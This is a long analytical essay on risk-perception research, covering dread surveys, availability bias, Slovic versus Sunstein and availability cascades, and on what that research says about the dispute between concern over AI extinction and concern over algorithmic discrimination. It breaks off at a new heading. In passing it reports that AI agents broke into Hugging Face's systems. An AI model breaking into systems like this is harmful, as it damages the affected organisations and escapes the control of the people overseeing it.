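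Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the doom story "the narrative of Big Tech". They quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Politicians' use of the idea lends this some support. Sinha reports that in September President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, which is an argument for going faster.

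But the charge doesn't fully explain why people believe in the danger. Companies may have helped spread the idea, but Yudkowsky was already writing about extinction from AI in 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. Some people who repeat the idea have also given up good jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The commercial motive for warning of extinction is also unclear. A company gains when investors think its product is powerful, but it can usually convince them of that without saying the product might kill people. Warnings of extinction may frighten customers, and opposing lawyers could quote them if the company is sued. On the other hand, if the warnings lead to strict rules, a large company can benefit when smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

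Asking for a slowdown ought to be better evidence of sincerity than warning of danger. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A slowdown could cost many of them money. But they asked only for the tools, and a slowdown that bound every company would also protect the current leaders from being overtaken. Comparing what the companies tell the public about danger with what their lobbyists ask legislators for would be a more revealing test.

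Even a proven motive would not make the warnings false. AI executives' warnings deserve some skepticism, and so do their assurances that a model is under control. Skepticism should be greatest where outsiders cannot check the claim, as with the evidence about faster AI research that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It should be much lower for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the company was not the only source: a victim outside it was affected, and investigators from other organisations examined the records.

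## What dread measures, and whether it is an error

Psychologists measure dread with questionnaires. Critics who say that dread drives the fear of extinction assume that an AI catastrophe would score high on these questionnaires and that a high score is a sign of bad judgement. The first assumption is plausible but almost untested, and researchers have disagreed about the second for decades.

### How the surveys work

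Psychologists measure dread with the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few underlying dimensions. *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used this method to survey Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccination, handguns and nuclear power.

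Some participants ranked the 30 activities by the risk of dying from each. They gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. Finally, they rated all 30 on nine qualities, using seven-point scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans, keeping the hazards and nearly all the wording. These are the nine scales, with the average ratings their participants gave three of the hazards:

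| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Timing of the harm | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
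| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Pattern of deaths | one at a time | many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Gut reaction | calm | dread | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Outcome of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Researchers then check which scales rise and fall together across the hazards. In 2013, the hazards people dreaded more also tended to be the ones they expected to be fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match) and to kill many people at once (0.68). Risks that seemed less known to the people exposed also tended to seem less known to science (0.85). When several scales move together, one number can stand in for all of them. Factor analysis finds the few numbers that reproduce most of the ratings. In 1978 two were enough, and the researchers called them dread and unknown risk.

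The dimension called dread draws on several survey questions, only one of which is about gut reactions. A hazard can score high mainly because people think it is deadly and catastrophic, even if hardly anyone feels terror when thinking about it. Critics who accuse the catastrophe-focused side of dread usually mean the feeling, which is narrower than what the surveys measure.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes the surveys' purpose as helping policymakers anticipate how the public will respond to hazards and communicate better about them, so the surveys weren't designed to find out who is right.

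### Nuclear power and the experts

The best evidence that dread separates lay people from experts comes from *Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979). Four groups ranked the 30 hazards by risk: League members, students, Active Club members and experts. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the League members and students did. The experts ranked surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the other groups did.

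The researchers had technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have equated risk with yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But the researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from those groups' own judgments of how dreaded and how lethal each hazard was, and how many people it would kill in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

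Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but they provoked nothing like this reaction.

All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine qualities. The experts apparently agreed that nuclear power was involuntary and dreaded, but did not count this when rating its risk. To that extent, the groups disagreed about what "risk" means.

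They also disagreed about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it in a given year at about 2 million to 1. The official figures are also open to some doubt, because a review committee quoted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) was "certain" the study had understated its margins of error. Even so, much of what looks like an emotional reaction to nuclear power could be a belief that it might kill a vast number of people.

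People who fear extinction from AI may be in the same position. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to kill billions will probably dread it, call it uncontrollable and rate it as very risky. Those answers would correlate even if arguments had convinced the person first and the dread came later.

People don't necessarily most want action on the hazards they rate riskiest. In 1978, they mostly did want the largest reductions for those hazards, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the question, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 hazards but on average found that level of risk about acceptable, while they wanted motor vehicles to be several times safer. The acceptability answers are noisy, since the same people apparently wanted skiing to be about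 ten times safer. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people want governments to tackle the risks they fear most first.

### How stable the dimensions are

Americans ranked the hazards in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The two rankings correlate at 0.83, although the 1978 sample came from one fairly liberal group in Oregon and the 2013 sample came from across the country. Nuclear power was still near the top in 2013, second to handguns.

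The qualities that make up each dimension have been less stable. Whether people chose the risk and whether they can control it have been the least stable, and these two matter most to the argument about values. In 1978, involuntariness was grouped with unknown risk. By 2013 it was part of dread, along with lack of control. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed American surveys about COVID-19, mpox (formerly monkeypox) and the vaccines against them. Fatality, catastrophic impact and the feeling of dread went together for all four, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor for two of them.

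The 2026 result is a reason not to treat "dread" as a single thing. A person can object strongly to having a risk imposed on them without expecting it to be deadly, which is roughly how some people felt about vaccines. But the result doesn't directly retest the original finding, because it compares different people's answers about one hazard at a time, whereas the early studies compared average ratings across 30 hazards.

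A much larger study also did not clearly recover the original two dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, a data set they call the Basel Risk Norms. Two dimensions accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the nine qualities, and the first accounted for most of that. It covered fatality and dread and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each source was. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it didn't match unknown risk very well. Some scales expected to belong to unknown risk, such as newness, were at least as closely related to the first dimension.

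Hussain and colleagues then tried to predict the risk ratings without the nine qualities. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words associated with it. Embeddings built from the words people think of in response to other words predicted 75% of the variation in perceived risk, compared with 82% for the nine qualities. Using both raised the figure to 91%. The nine qualities therefore predict the ratings well but miss information that ordinary associations capture, some of which concerns emotion and how common a word is. Predicting the ratings well also doesn't show that people consult the nine qualities when they judge risk.

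### How people rate AI

The Basel Risk Norms include "artificial intelligence" as a single item, alongside things like vaccination and nuclear energy. People who rated it may have been thinking of ChatGPT, job losses or the end of the world.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 of them. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

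The two groups also traded off risks and benefits differently. In judging each development overall, the public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third. These ratios are approximate. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,100 Germans and reported weights of 0.50 for risk and 0.71 for benefit, which puts risk at about 70% of benefit.

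Both groups gave benefits more weight than risks, which doesn't fit the picture of a public too frightened to think about benefits. The likelihood of a development had no significant effect on how good or bad the Germans thought it was, but this doesn't show probability neglect. The question asked how they would feel about the development "should it come true", so they had no reason to take its likelihood into account.

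It would be wrong to treat the lower ratings from experts in the AI survey as a correction of the public's, though one might treat the 1979 experts' ratings that way. The 1979 experts could draw on yearly deaths from swimming or surgery, and the researchers could check their ratings against the figures. Nobody has such figures for AI systems that consider humans a threat. The AI experts also belonged to the field whose products they were rating. Slovic had found a similar problem among toxicologists, with those in industry far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities.

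Feelings about AI in general could influence both kinds of rating. Gabbiadini (2024) found that perceived social risk and perceived social value are opposed dimensions in how people see AI. In earlier experiments on other technologies, Slovic found that telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, and the reverse. If the same happens with AI, the public's worry about a particular danger may partly reflect a general dislike of the technology, and the experts' calm may partly reflect enthusiasm for it.

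Neither of the studies by Brauner and colleagues measured dread. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. AI ranked high on both dread and unknown risk, as nuclear power had in the early studies.

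That is only weak evidence that AI has become the new nuclear power. The researchers defined AI as generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video. Most of the other hazards, including malware and phishing, also fell on the high-dread side, and dread was moderate for all of them. AI stood out because participants found it unfamiliar. They also rated it, along with browsing the internet, as the least risky of the seven hazards. Stolen passwords, identity theft and malware worried them far more.

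High dread and low risk can go together because the dread score averaged five questions, including how many people are exposed and whether they chose to be. Generative AI could have scored high because it is widespread and people feel they have little say over their exposure. An IT company funded the study and employed one of its authors, though Carbone and colleagues state that the funder had no role in it.

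None of these studies scores catastrophic AI risk and algorithmic bias separately on the scales for dread and unknown risk, and no other study seems to. Without such a study, the claim that dread explains why people put extinction first is a guess based on nuclear power. Extinction would probably score near the top, since several of the scales measure the potential for mass death.

For the same reason, the original questionnaire might understate how much people dread algorithmic harm. Participants had to consider the risk of dying, but being wrongly refused a benefit rarely kills anyone, and when it does, the death is hard to trace to the refusal. A family ordered to repay tens of thousands of euros may dread the next letter from the tax office, but a scale from "certain not to be fatal" to "certain to be fatal" doesn't measure that dread. A fair comparison would need questions about losing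 a home or a job, and answers from people who have dealt with such systems as well as from those who have only read about them.

### Slovic's defence of lay judgement

Suppose a good study found that people dread an AI catastrophe far more than anything algorithms do today. Their greater dread would be an error only if the qualities that make a risk dreaded should not count in setting priorities, and Slovic has long argued that many of them should.

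Suppose two factories are each expected to kill one person a year. In the first, the victims are well-paid workers who knew the danger when they took the job. In the second, they are neighbours who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the factory. The factories rank equally by expected deaths, but many people would close the second one first, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

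Slovic and colleagues listed several qualities that such tables leave out, including whether a risk is voluntary or controllable, whether it threatens future generations, and whether the people who bear it also get the benefits. They were responding to researchers such as Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee, who in 1979 ranked many hazards by how much they shorten the average life and proposed that this ranking should roughly be "society's order of priorities". Slovic and colleagues did not consider comparing hazards a way of making decisions. They cited a calculation that an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75 years old, which implies nothing about what anybody should do.

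They also defended public fear of nuclear power on factual grounds. Experts had too little experience of reactor accidents to rely on counts alone, so they also used judgement, and they had been wrong before, as when they let people watch atomic bomb tests from close range. Fischhoff went further in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, and called the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived. In his view, lay people and experts are often solving different problems. For example, an analyst who adds up total costs and benefits has left out who bears the costs and who gets the benefits.

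Slovic came to describe lay people and experts as having "rival rationalities", and thought each group should respect the other's. He did not think lay people are always right, and the same 1980 chapter describes large mistakes in how people estimate causes of death.

### Sunstein's objections

In *The Laws of Fear*, a long review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Sunstein (2001) thought those mistakes mattered more than Slovic allowed. He began with a comparison the US Environmental Protection Agency had made in the late 1980s. The public's main health worries included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the agency's experts did not rank at all. The public ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the bottom of its list, but the experts considered it a high risk. The agency noted with concern that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

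Sunstein saw a problem in how the surveys produce their evidence. Researchers supply the qualities, such as consent or effects on future generations, and ask participants to rate hazards on them. Participants do not say unprompted that they care about these qualities. People who wrongly think a hazard kills many thousands might well rate it badly on every scale, and their ratings would look just like considered values.

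Some of the rankings support this. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th. Smoking tobacco is no less voluntary than smoking marijuana, and its risks are no more unfairly distributed. The simplest explanation is that people thought tobacco killed far more smokers than marijuana did. Pesticides came 7th and X-rays 30th, which is also hard to explain by values alone.

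Sunstein was particularly doubtful about dread. Saying that people dread a hazard is more or less saying that they fear it, so it is hardly surprising that they also call it risky. The objection works well against the question about gut reactions, and the Basel data give it some support because dread, fatality and perceived risk are so closely related there. It doesn't work against the question about choice, because a person can say that they did not choose a risk without saying how large it is.

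It is also hard to classify risks as voluntary or involuntary. People can choose not to fly, yet they describe the risk of flying as outside their control. Many smokers want to stop and can't. Sunstein proposed asking instead whether people know about a risk and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to avoid it. These questions are easier to answer, and the answers to both are matters of degree.

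Sunstein also considered another explanation, from the political scientist Howard Margolis, that people sometimes see a risk and overlook what they would lose by removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the danger was small. When the parents learned that the work would close schools for weeks, many of them changed their minds. People may also overlook losses when they answer surveys about slowing down AI, or about banning software that also speeds up honest claims, if the questions don't mention those losses.

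Sunstein concluded that policy should usually follow the evidence about actual harm, and that governments should "respond to people's values, not to their errors". Despite his disagreement with Slovic, he called experts who look only at the number of deaths "genuinely obtuse", and thought it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly affect children. But he denied that this amounts to a separate kind of rationality.

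The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of the gap between lay people and experts comes from values and how much from mistakes. Sunstein suggested testing this by asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If they give accurate numbers and still rank the hazards differently from experts, values probably explain the difference. In Slovic's own data, people often get the numbers wrong, which favours Sunstein, but the data don't show how people would rank the hazards if they were given the correct numbers.

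The test would work for some present-day harms. Researchers could tell people how many claims a system wrongly refused and see whether they still cared more about those refusals than about a more common but less discriminatory mistake. For catastrophic AI risk, researchers have no correct number to give them, so Sunstein's advice to follow the evidence is hard to apply.

### Consent and fairness in both kinds of AI risk

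Slovic had nuclear power and chemicals in mind, but his defence applies just as well to the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, so it does not help only the side that worries about catastrophe. Parents did not choose to have a model score them. Sunstein's two questions also suggest that the risk was involuntary, since most parents presumably did not know about the scoring, and they could have avoided it only by giving up money they needed for childcare. The model also used citizenship, so the risk fell more heavily on some families than on others, while any savings from catching fraud went to taxpayers in general.

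An AI catastrophe would be involuntary for almost everyone. A few companies decide whether to train a more powerful model, and the rest of the world has no practical way to opt out. Shareholders and heavy users would benefit most from advanced AI, but a catastrophe that killed them would also kill a farmer who has never used a chatbot. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and they can't consent to that risk.

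So people on either side can appeal to consent and fairness, and neither side can dismiss the other's concern as mere emotion. But only qualities on which the two risks differ can affect which should come first. If a harm matters twice as much when nobody consented to it, then both the wrongful refusals and the catastrophe matter twice as much, and their ranking stays the same.

Writers who focus on present harms give extra weight to harm that falls mainly on people with little power, whereas extinction would kill everyone. That extra weight would have to be very large for present harms to take priority over a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, but a modest weight might be enough if the chance is tiny.

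Catastrophic potential is a difference in the other direction, but it is easy to count twice. Expected harm already includes the number of deaths. Someone who calculates that a small chance of extinction amounts to millions of expected deaths, and then adds extra weight because extinction kills so many people, has counted those deaths twice. Some extra weight could still be justified, because losing everyone is arguably worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents over many centuries, which would leave families, countries and descendants. That argument is about the value of humanity's survival, and people can make it without feeling dread.

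Risk ratings also depend on who answers the questionnaire. Slovic found that white men in the United States rated nearly every hazard as less risky than white women and non-white people did. About 30% of the white men accounted for the difference. They tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative, and they felt more in control of risks to their health. Sunstein pointed out that the data don't show whether these men were better informed about the hazards or merely more secure. Either could be true of people who rate an AI risk as low. An engineer with savings may worry less about a faulty benefits system because it will never assess them, which would be a poor reason to give that risk low priority.

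Dread is harder to defend as a value once fatality, consent and fairness have been counted separately. Fear is unpleasant, and it can be expensive. Slovic noted that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and reduced operation of reactors around the world. If millions of people are afraid of AI, their fear is a real harm, but a government could reduce it with honest reassurance as well as by preventing a catastrophe. If reassurance would be false, the case for prevention depends on the danger itself.

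Calling a hazard new and poorly understood means that any estimate of its risk could be badly wrong, so unknown risk is not really a value either. Slovic and colleagues quote the physicist John Holdren, who argued in 1976 that nuclear plants were so complex that analysts could easily have made a serious mistake, which made their tiny accident probabilities meaningless. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that an analysis has missed something important, a calculated risk of one in a billion gives us very little information. The same applies to a claim that an AI catastrophe is practically impossible, although a mistaken analysis can also make a safe system look dangerous.

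## Whether memorable examples distort judgements of risk

Each side in the AI dispute blames the other's priorities on availability as well as dread. Films and headlines supposedly make a machine takeover too easy to imagine, and court cases supposedly do the same for biased algorithms. Both sides assume that people's estimates of a risk depend heavily on what they happen to have seen and heard. Psychologists have often tested this assumption on causes of death, because they can compare people's guesses with official statistics.

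### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students in Oregon and 77 local members of the League of Women Voters. The 41 causes ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a random American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was.

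Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it as the more common cause of death. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. But they were much worse at judging the size of the difference, and a typical student was off by a factor of more than 20.

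A wrong answer about a pair doesn't reveal which of the two causes someone misjudged, so the researchers also asked 74 other students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. As a guide, they told some of the students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the results, using a type of average (the geometric mean) that limits the effect of extreme guesses:

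| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by students given the motor vehicle figure | Estimate by students given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
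| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students generally guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. This could happen even without the influence of news coverage. People who are unsure of a number often start from one they have and adjust too little, which would also explain why the students who started from 50,000 guessed higher for 34 of the 41 causes.

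Availability better explains why people gave such different estimates for causes that killed similar numbers. Tornadoes and lightning each killed about 100 Americans a year, but the estimates for tornadoes were five to seven times as high. The researchers read a local newspaper for every other month of a year and found reports of 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. The newspaper also reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common, and never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer.

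Slovic and colleagues describe a follow-up that found similar coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. People's estimates were higher for causes with more reported deaths, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. They warned that this did not prove newspapers had misled anyone, because editors might also be printing what readers already thought important.

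### Warning people about the bias

Warning people that memory and publicity can mislead them did not clearly improve their judgements in one experiment. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 30 students a written explanation of how imagination, memory and news coverage can distort estimates, and asked them to avoid these distortions. The students then judged 31 of the original pairs, most of which earlier participants had got badly wrong. Another 22 students judged the same pairs without the explanation. The warned students were the most accurate group on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12 and the original participants on nine.

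The researchers then gave other students an easier task. They showed them the earlier average answers for 19 pairs, told them that all of these were seriously wrong and asked for better ones. About 54% of answers were improvements among students who also read about the sources of the error, compared with about 52% among those who didn't.

Each experiment had fewer than 60 students, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that pointing out the other side's availability bias would settle the AI dispute. A researcher who suspects that a vivid example such as *The Terminator* has influenced their estimate of extinction risk still doesn't know whether the estimate is wrong, or by how much.

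People can also be very confident in these mistaken judgements. In another follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides.

### A reanalysis of the evidence

The 1978 study became a textbook example of how the news distorts people's sense of risk. But Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the original researchers had never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from undramatic ones. Pachur searched 816 articles and found two studies that had repeated the work and measured both people's estimates and media coverage, one from Germany with 45 participants and one from Switzerland with 85. Pachur was a co-author of both.

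Pachur classed 22 of the causes of death as dramatic, such as homicide and tornadoes, and 17 as undramatic, such as diabetes and stroke. As a check, 250 people rated how dramatic they found each cause. Pachur then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. If the news exaggerates homicide and people believe the news, homicide should rank higher by coverage and by estimates than by actual deaths.

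The media gave too much coverage to dramatic deaths in all three studies, but people overestimated those deaths only in the original American one. Pachur tested whether drama affects estimates using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The American data favoured an effect by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each favoured no effect by about 5 to 1, and the three studies together favoured no effect by about 7 to 1.

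The number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. The evidence was about 120 to 1 in favour of this link, and about 6 to 1 against a link with media coverage. Relying on people they knew was sensible, because deaths in these circles matched the national statistics somewhat better than media coverage did.

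The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Rankings miss any exaggeration that leaves the order of the causes unchanged, and the German and Swiss studies were small. Pachur also sorted the causes partly by the 1978 paper's own list of overestimated, "sensational" deaths, which made an effect easier to find in the 1978 data. But the 250 independent ratings gave the same pattern, so his sorting can't fully explain it. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates from studies without media data, the overall evidence still leaned against an effect but became inconclusive. One of the two measures of drama suggested a small effect in the expected direction.

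Dramatic news may therefore distort people's estimates a little, but probably much less than the textbooks suggest.

### Headlines and colleagues

People who think headlines cause exaggerated fears of AI can no longer rely on the 1978 study. Showing that newspapers give a risk too much space doesn't show that readers overestimate it. If readers mostly ignore the news when they estimate deaths from floods, they might also ignore it when they judge the risks of AI.

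But the news could matter more for AI than for floods and strokes, because people have so few cases of their own to draw on. Most adults know someone who has had a stroke, but nobody has lost a relative to a rogue AI system, and someone whose friend lost a benefit may not know that software was involved. People may therefore have to rely on the news or on fiction. Pachur's conclusion is also limited to estimates of how often something happens. News coverage could still affect how worried people are or what they want the government to do, and Pachur describes the evidence on worry as mixed.

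People who argue about AI professionally may be influenced more by what they hear at work than by the news when they judge its risks. Someone at an AI safety organisation hears colleagues discuss deceptive models, while a lawyer at a welfare charity meets families who have lost their benefits. This is an inference from studies of ordinary causes of death, and no study seems to have tested it in AI researchers.

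If people judge AI risks by the cases they hear about from colleagues, that is more worrying than a reliance on headlines. People rarely choose their friends and relatives based on illness, so deaths among them are a reasonable sample of how people die. But people choose jobs partly because of what already worries them, which makes their colleagues' experiences a poor sample of AI's effects. Researchers could test this idea by asking people on both sides of the dispute how many cases of each kind they had heard about from colleagues, then checking whether the answers predicted their risk estimates better than their reading habits did.

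### Disasters outside anyone's experience

Availability can also make people underestimate a risk. Yudkowsky drew on older research when he compared people who dismiss extinction with residents of flood plains. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They struggled to imagine a flood that had never happened. People also buy much more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and gradually less as they forget it.

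This research is probably the best psychological support for the catastrophe-focused side. Humanity has survived every AI failure so far, which could easily make survival seem guaranteed. The comparison with floods is limited, though, because a hydrologist can use rainfall records and the shape of a valley to estimate how large a flood could get, and nobody has equally good data for an AI catastrophe.

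Another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of risks. Students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures each reason caused. The full diagram had six main reasons, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a category for everything else. Students who saw it put 7.8% of failures in the "everything else" category. Other students saw a version without three of the reasons. To account for the missing reasons, they should have put about 47% in that category, but their estimate was only about twice the first group's, and they gave too much weight to the reasons they could see. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly.

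Lists of AI risks could easily have the same effect. A company's safety framework that covers weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control might lead readers to overestimate those three dangers and forget discrimination, even if everything in it is true. A fairness audit that checks only for discrimination could make readers overlook the risk of the same model helping someone build a weapon. People who can't think of a plausible route to extinction may also be too quick to conclude that there isn't one.

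### When talk about a risk produces more talk

Availability can affect a whole society when people influence each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe an availability cascade as a spiral in which public talk makes a risk seem more plausible, which produces more talk. If millions of people see the same plane crash and each becomes afraid of flying, a cascade begins only when their fear starts to frighten other people. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous or foolish. Campaigners can also start a cascade deliberately by keeping striking cases in the news, which makes them what Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs".

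Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for one dollar. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses. In 1976 the canal overflowed after years of heavy rain, and newspapers began reporting residents' fears. Officials found cancer-causing chemicals in basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening.

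Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organising protests. She and other residents later decided to take a child's coffin to the state capitol, and she described this as "a way of keeping us in the news". In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

In 1980 a study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the study before other scientists had reviewed it, and The New York Times put it on the front page. Scientists eventually rejected it as flawed. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made little difference. In May, residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed a law that year to clean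 up waste sites across the country and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein think the government could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year by spending much less than that on better diet and exercise.

Kuran and Sunstein's account of the science at Love Canal reflects the evidence available in 1999, and they took much of the story from a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a sceptic about environmental scares. The residents also had reason to worry, because there was a great deal of chemical waste under their neighbourhood. Kuran and Sunstein admit to using vivid cases to persuade their own readers, and they accept that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Cascades can spread true beliefs as well as false ones, and Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples.

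In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly warned that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. Slovic and colleagues quote Rosenberg's 1978 summary of what followed. People at first praised the scientists for acting responsibly. The debate then became heated, and "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and some eventually vilified the scientists who had raised them. Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. However, Rosenberg's summary includes no survey data, so it is hard to know how many people changed their minds.

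The resemblance to AI is fairly close. AI researchers signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and Hubinger's September 2026 post got tens of millions of views. But two months before that post, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems. Either the increased talk or the new evidence could have changed the public's mind.

Social pressure could also make people seem more or less worried about a risk than they are. An employee of an AI company might exaggerate their fear of extinction if their colleagues all share it, or hide it if they think voicing it might harm their career. An official who thinks critics have exaggerated an algorithm's bias might keep quiet for fear of seeming indifferent to discrimination. Anonymous surveys could reveal a gap between what these people say publicly and what they believe.

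### Which AI harms the news covers

Extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI, at least until late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some negative effect of AI. About half (50.6%) mentioned harms to society, mainly economic ones such as job losses, or the use of AI to deceive people. About a third (32.9%) mentioned legal harms or violations of rights, including discrimination (13% of all articles).

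Only 7.2% of articles mentioned existential risks, a category that covered extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests. Another 8.3% mentioned dangerous or abusive content, which included instructions for chemical and biological weapons but also sexual images and harassment. Even broadly defined, then, catastrophic AI risk appeared in a small minority of articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

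These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and in a sample that people also sorted, about 15% of its choices were clearly wrong. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls. They also counted a brief mention the same as a front-page story, so extinction could have been covered more prominently than its share of articles suggests.

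There is also no way to tell whether 7.2% is too much. Researchers could show that newspapers exaggerated homicide because they knew how many people had died from it. For extinction, the right amount of coverage depends on the probability, which the two sides dispute. Even for discrimination, nobody has a complete count of cases to compare with the coverage.

### Making a risk feel close

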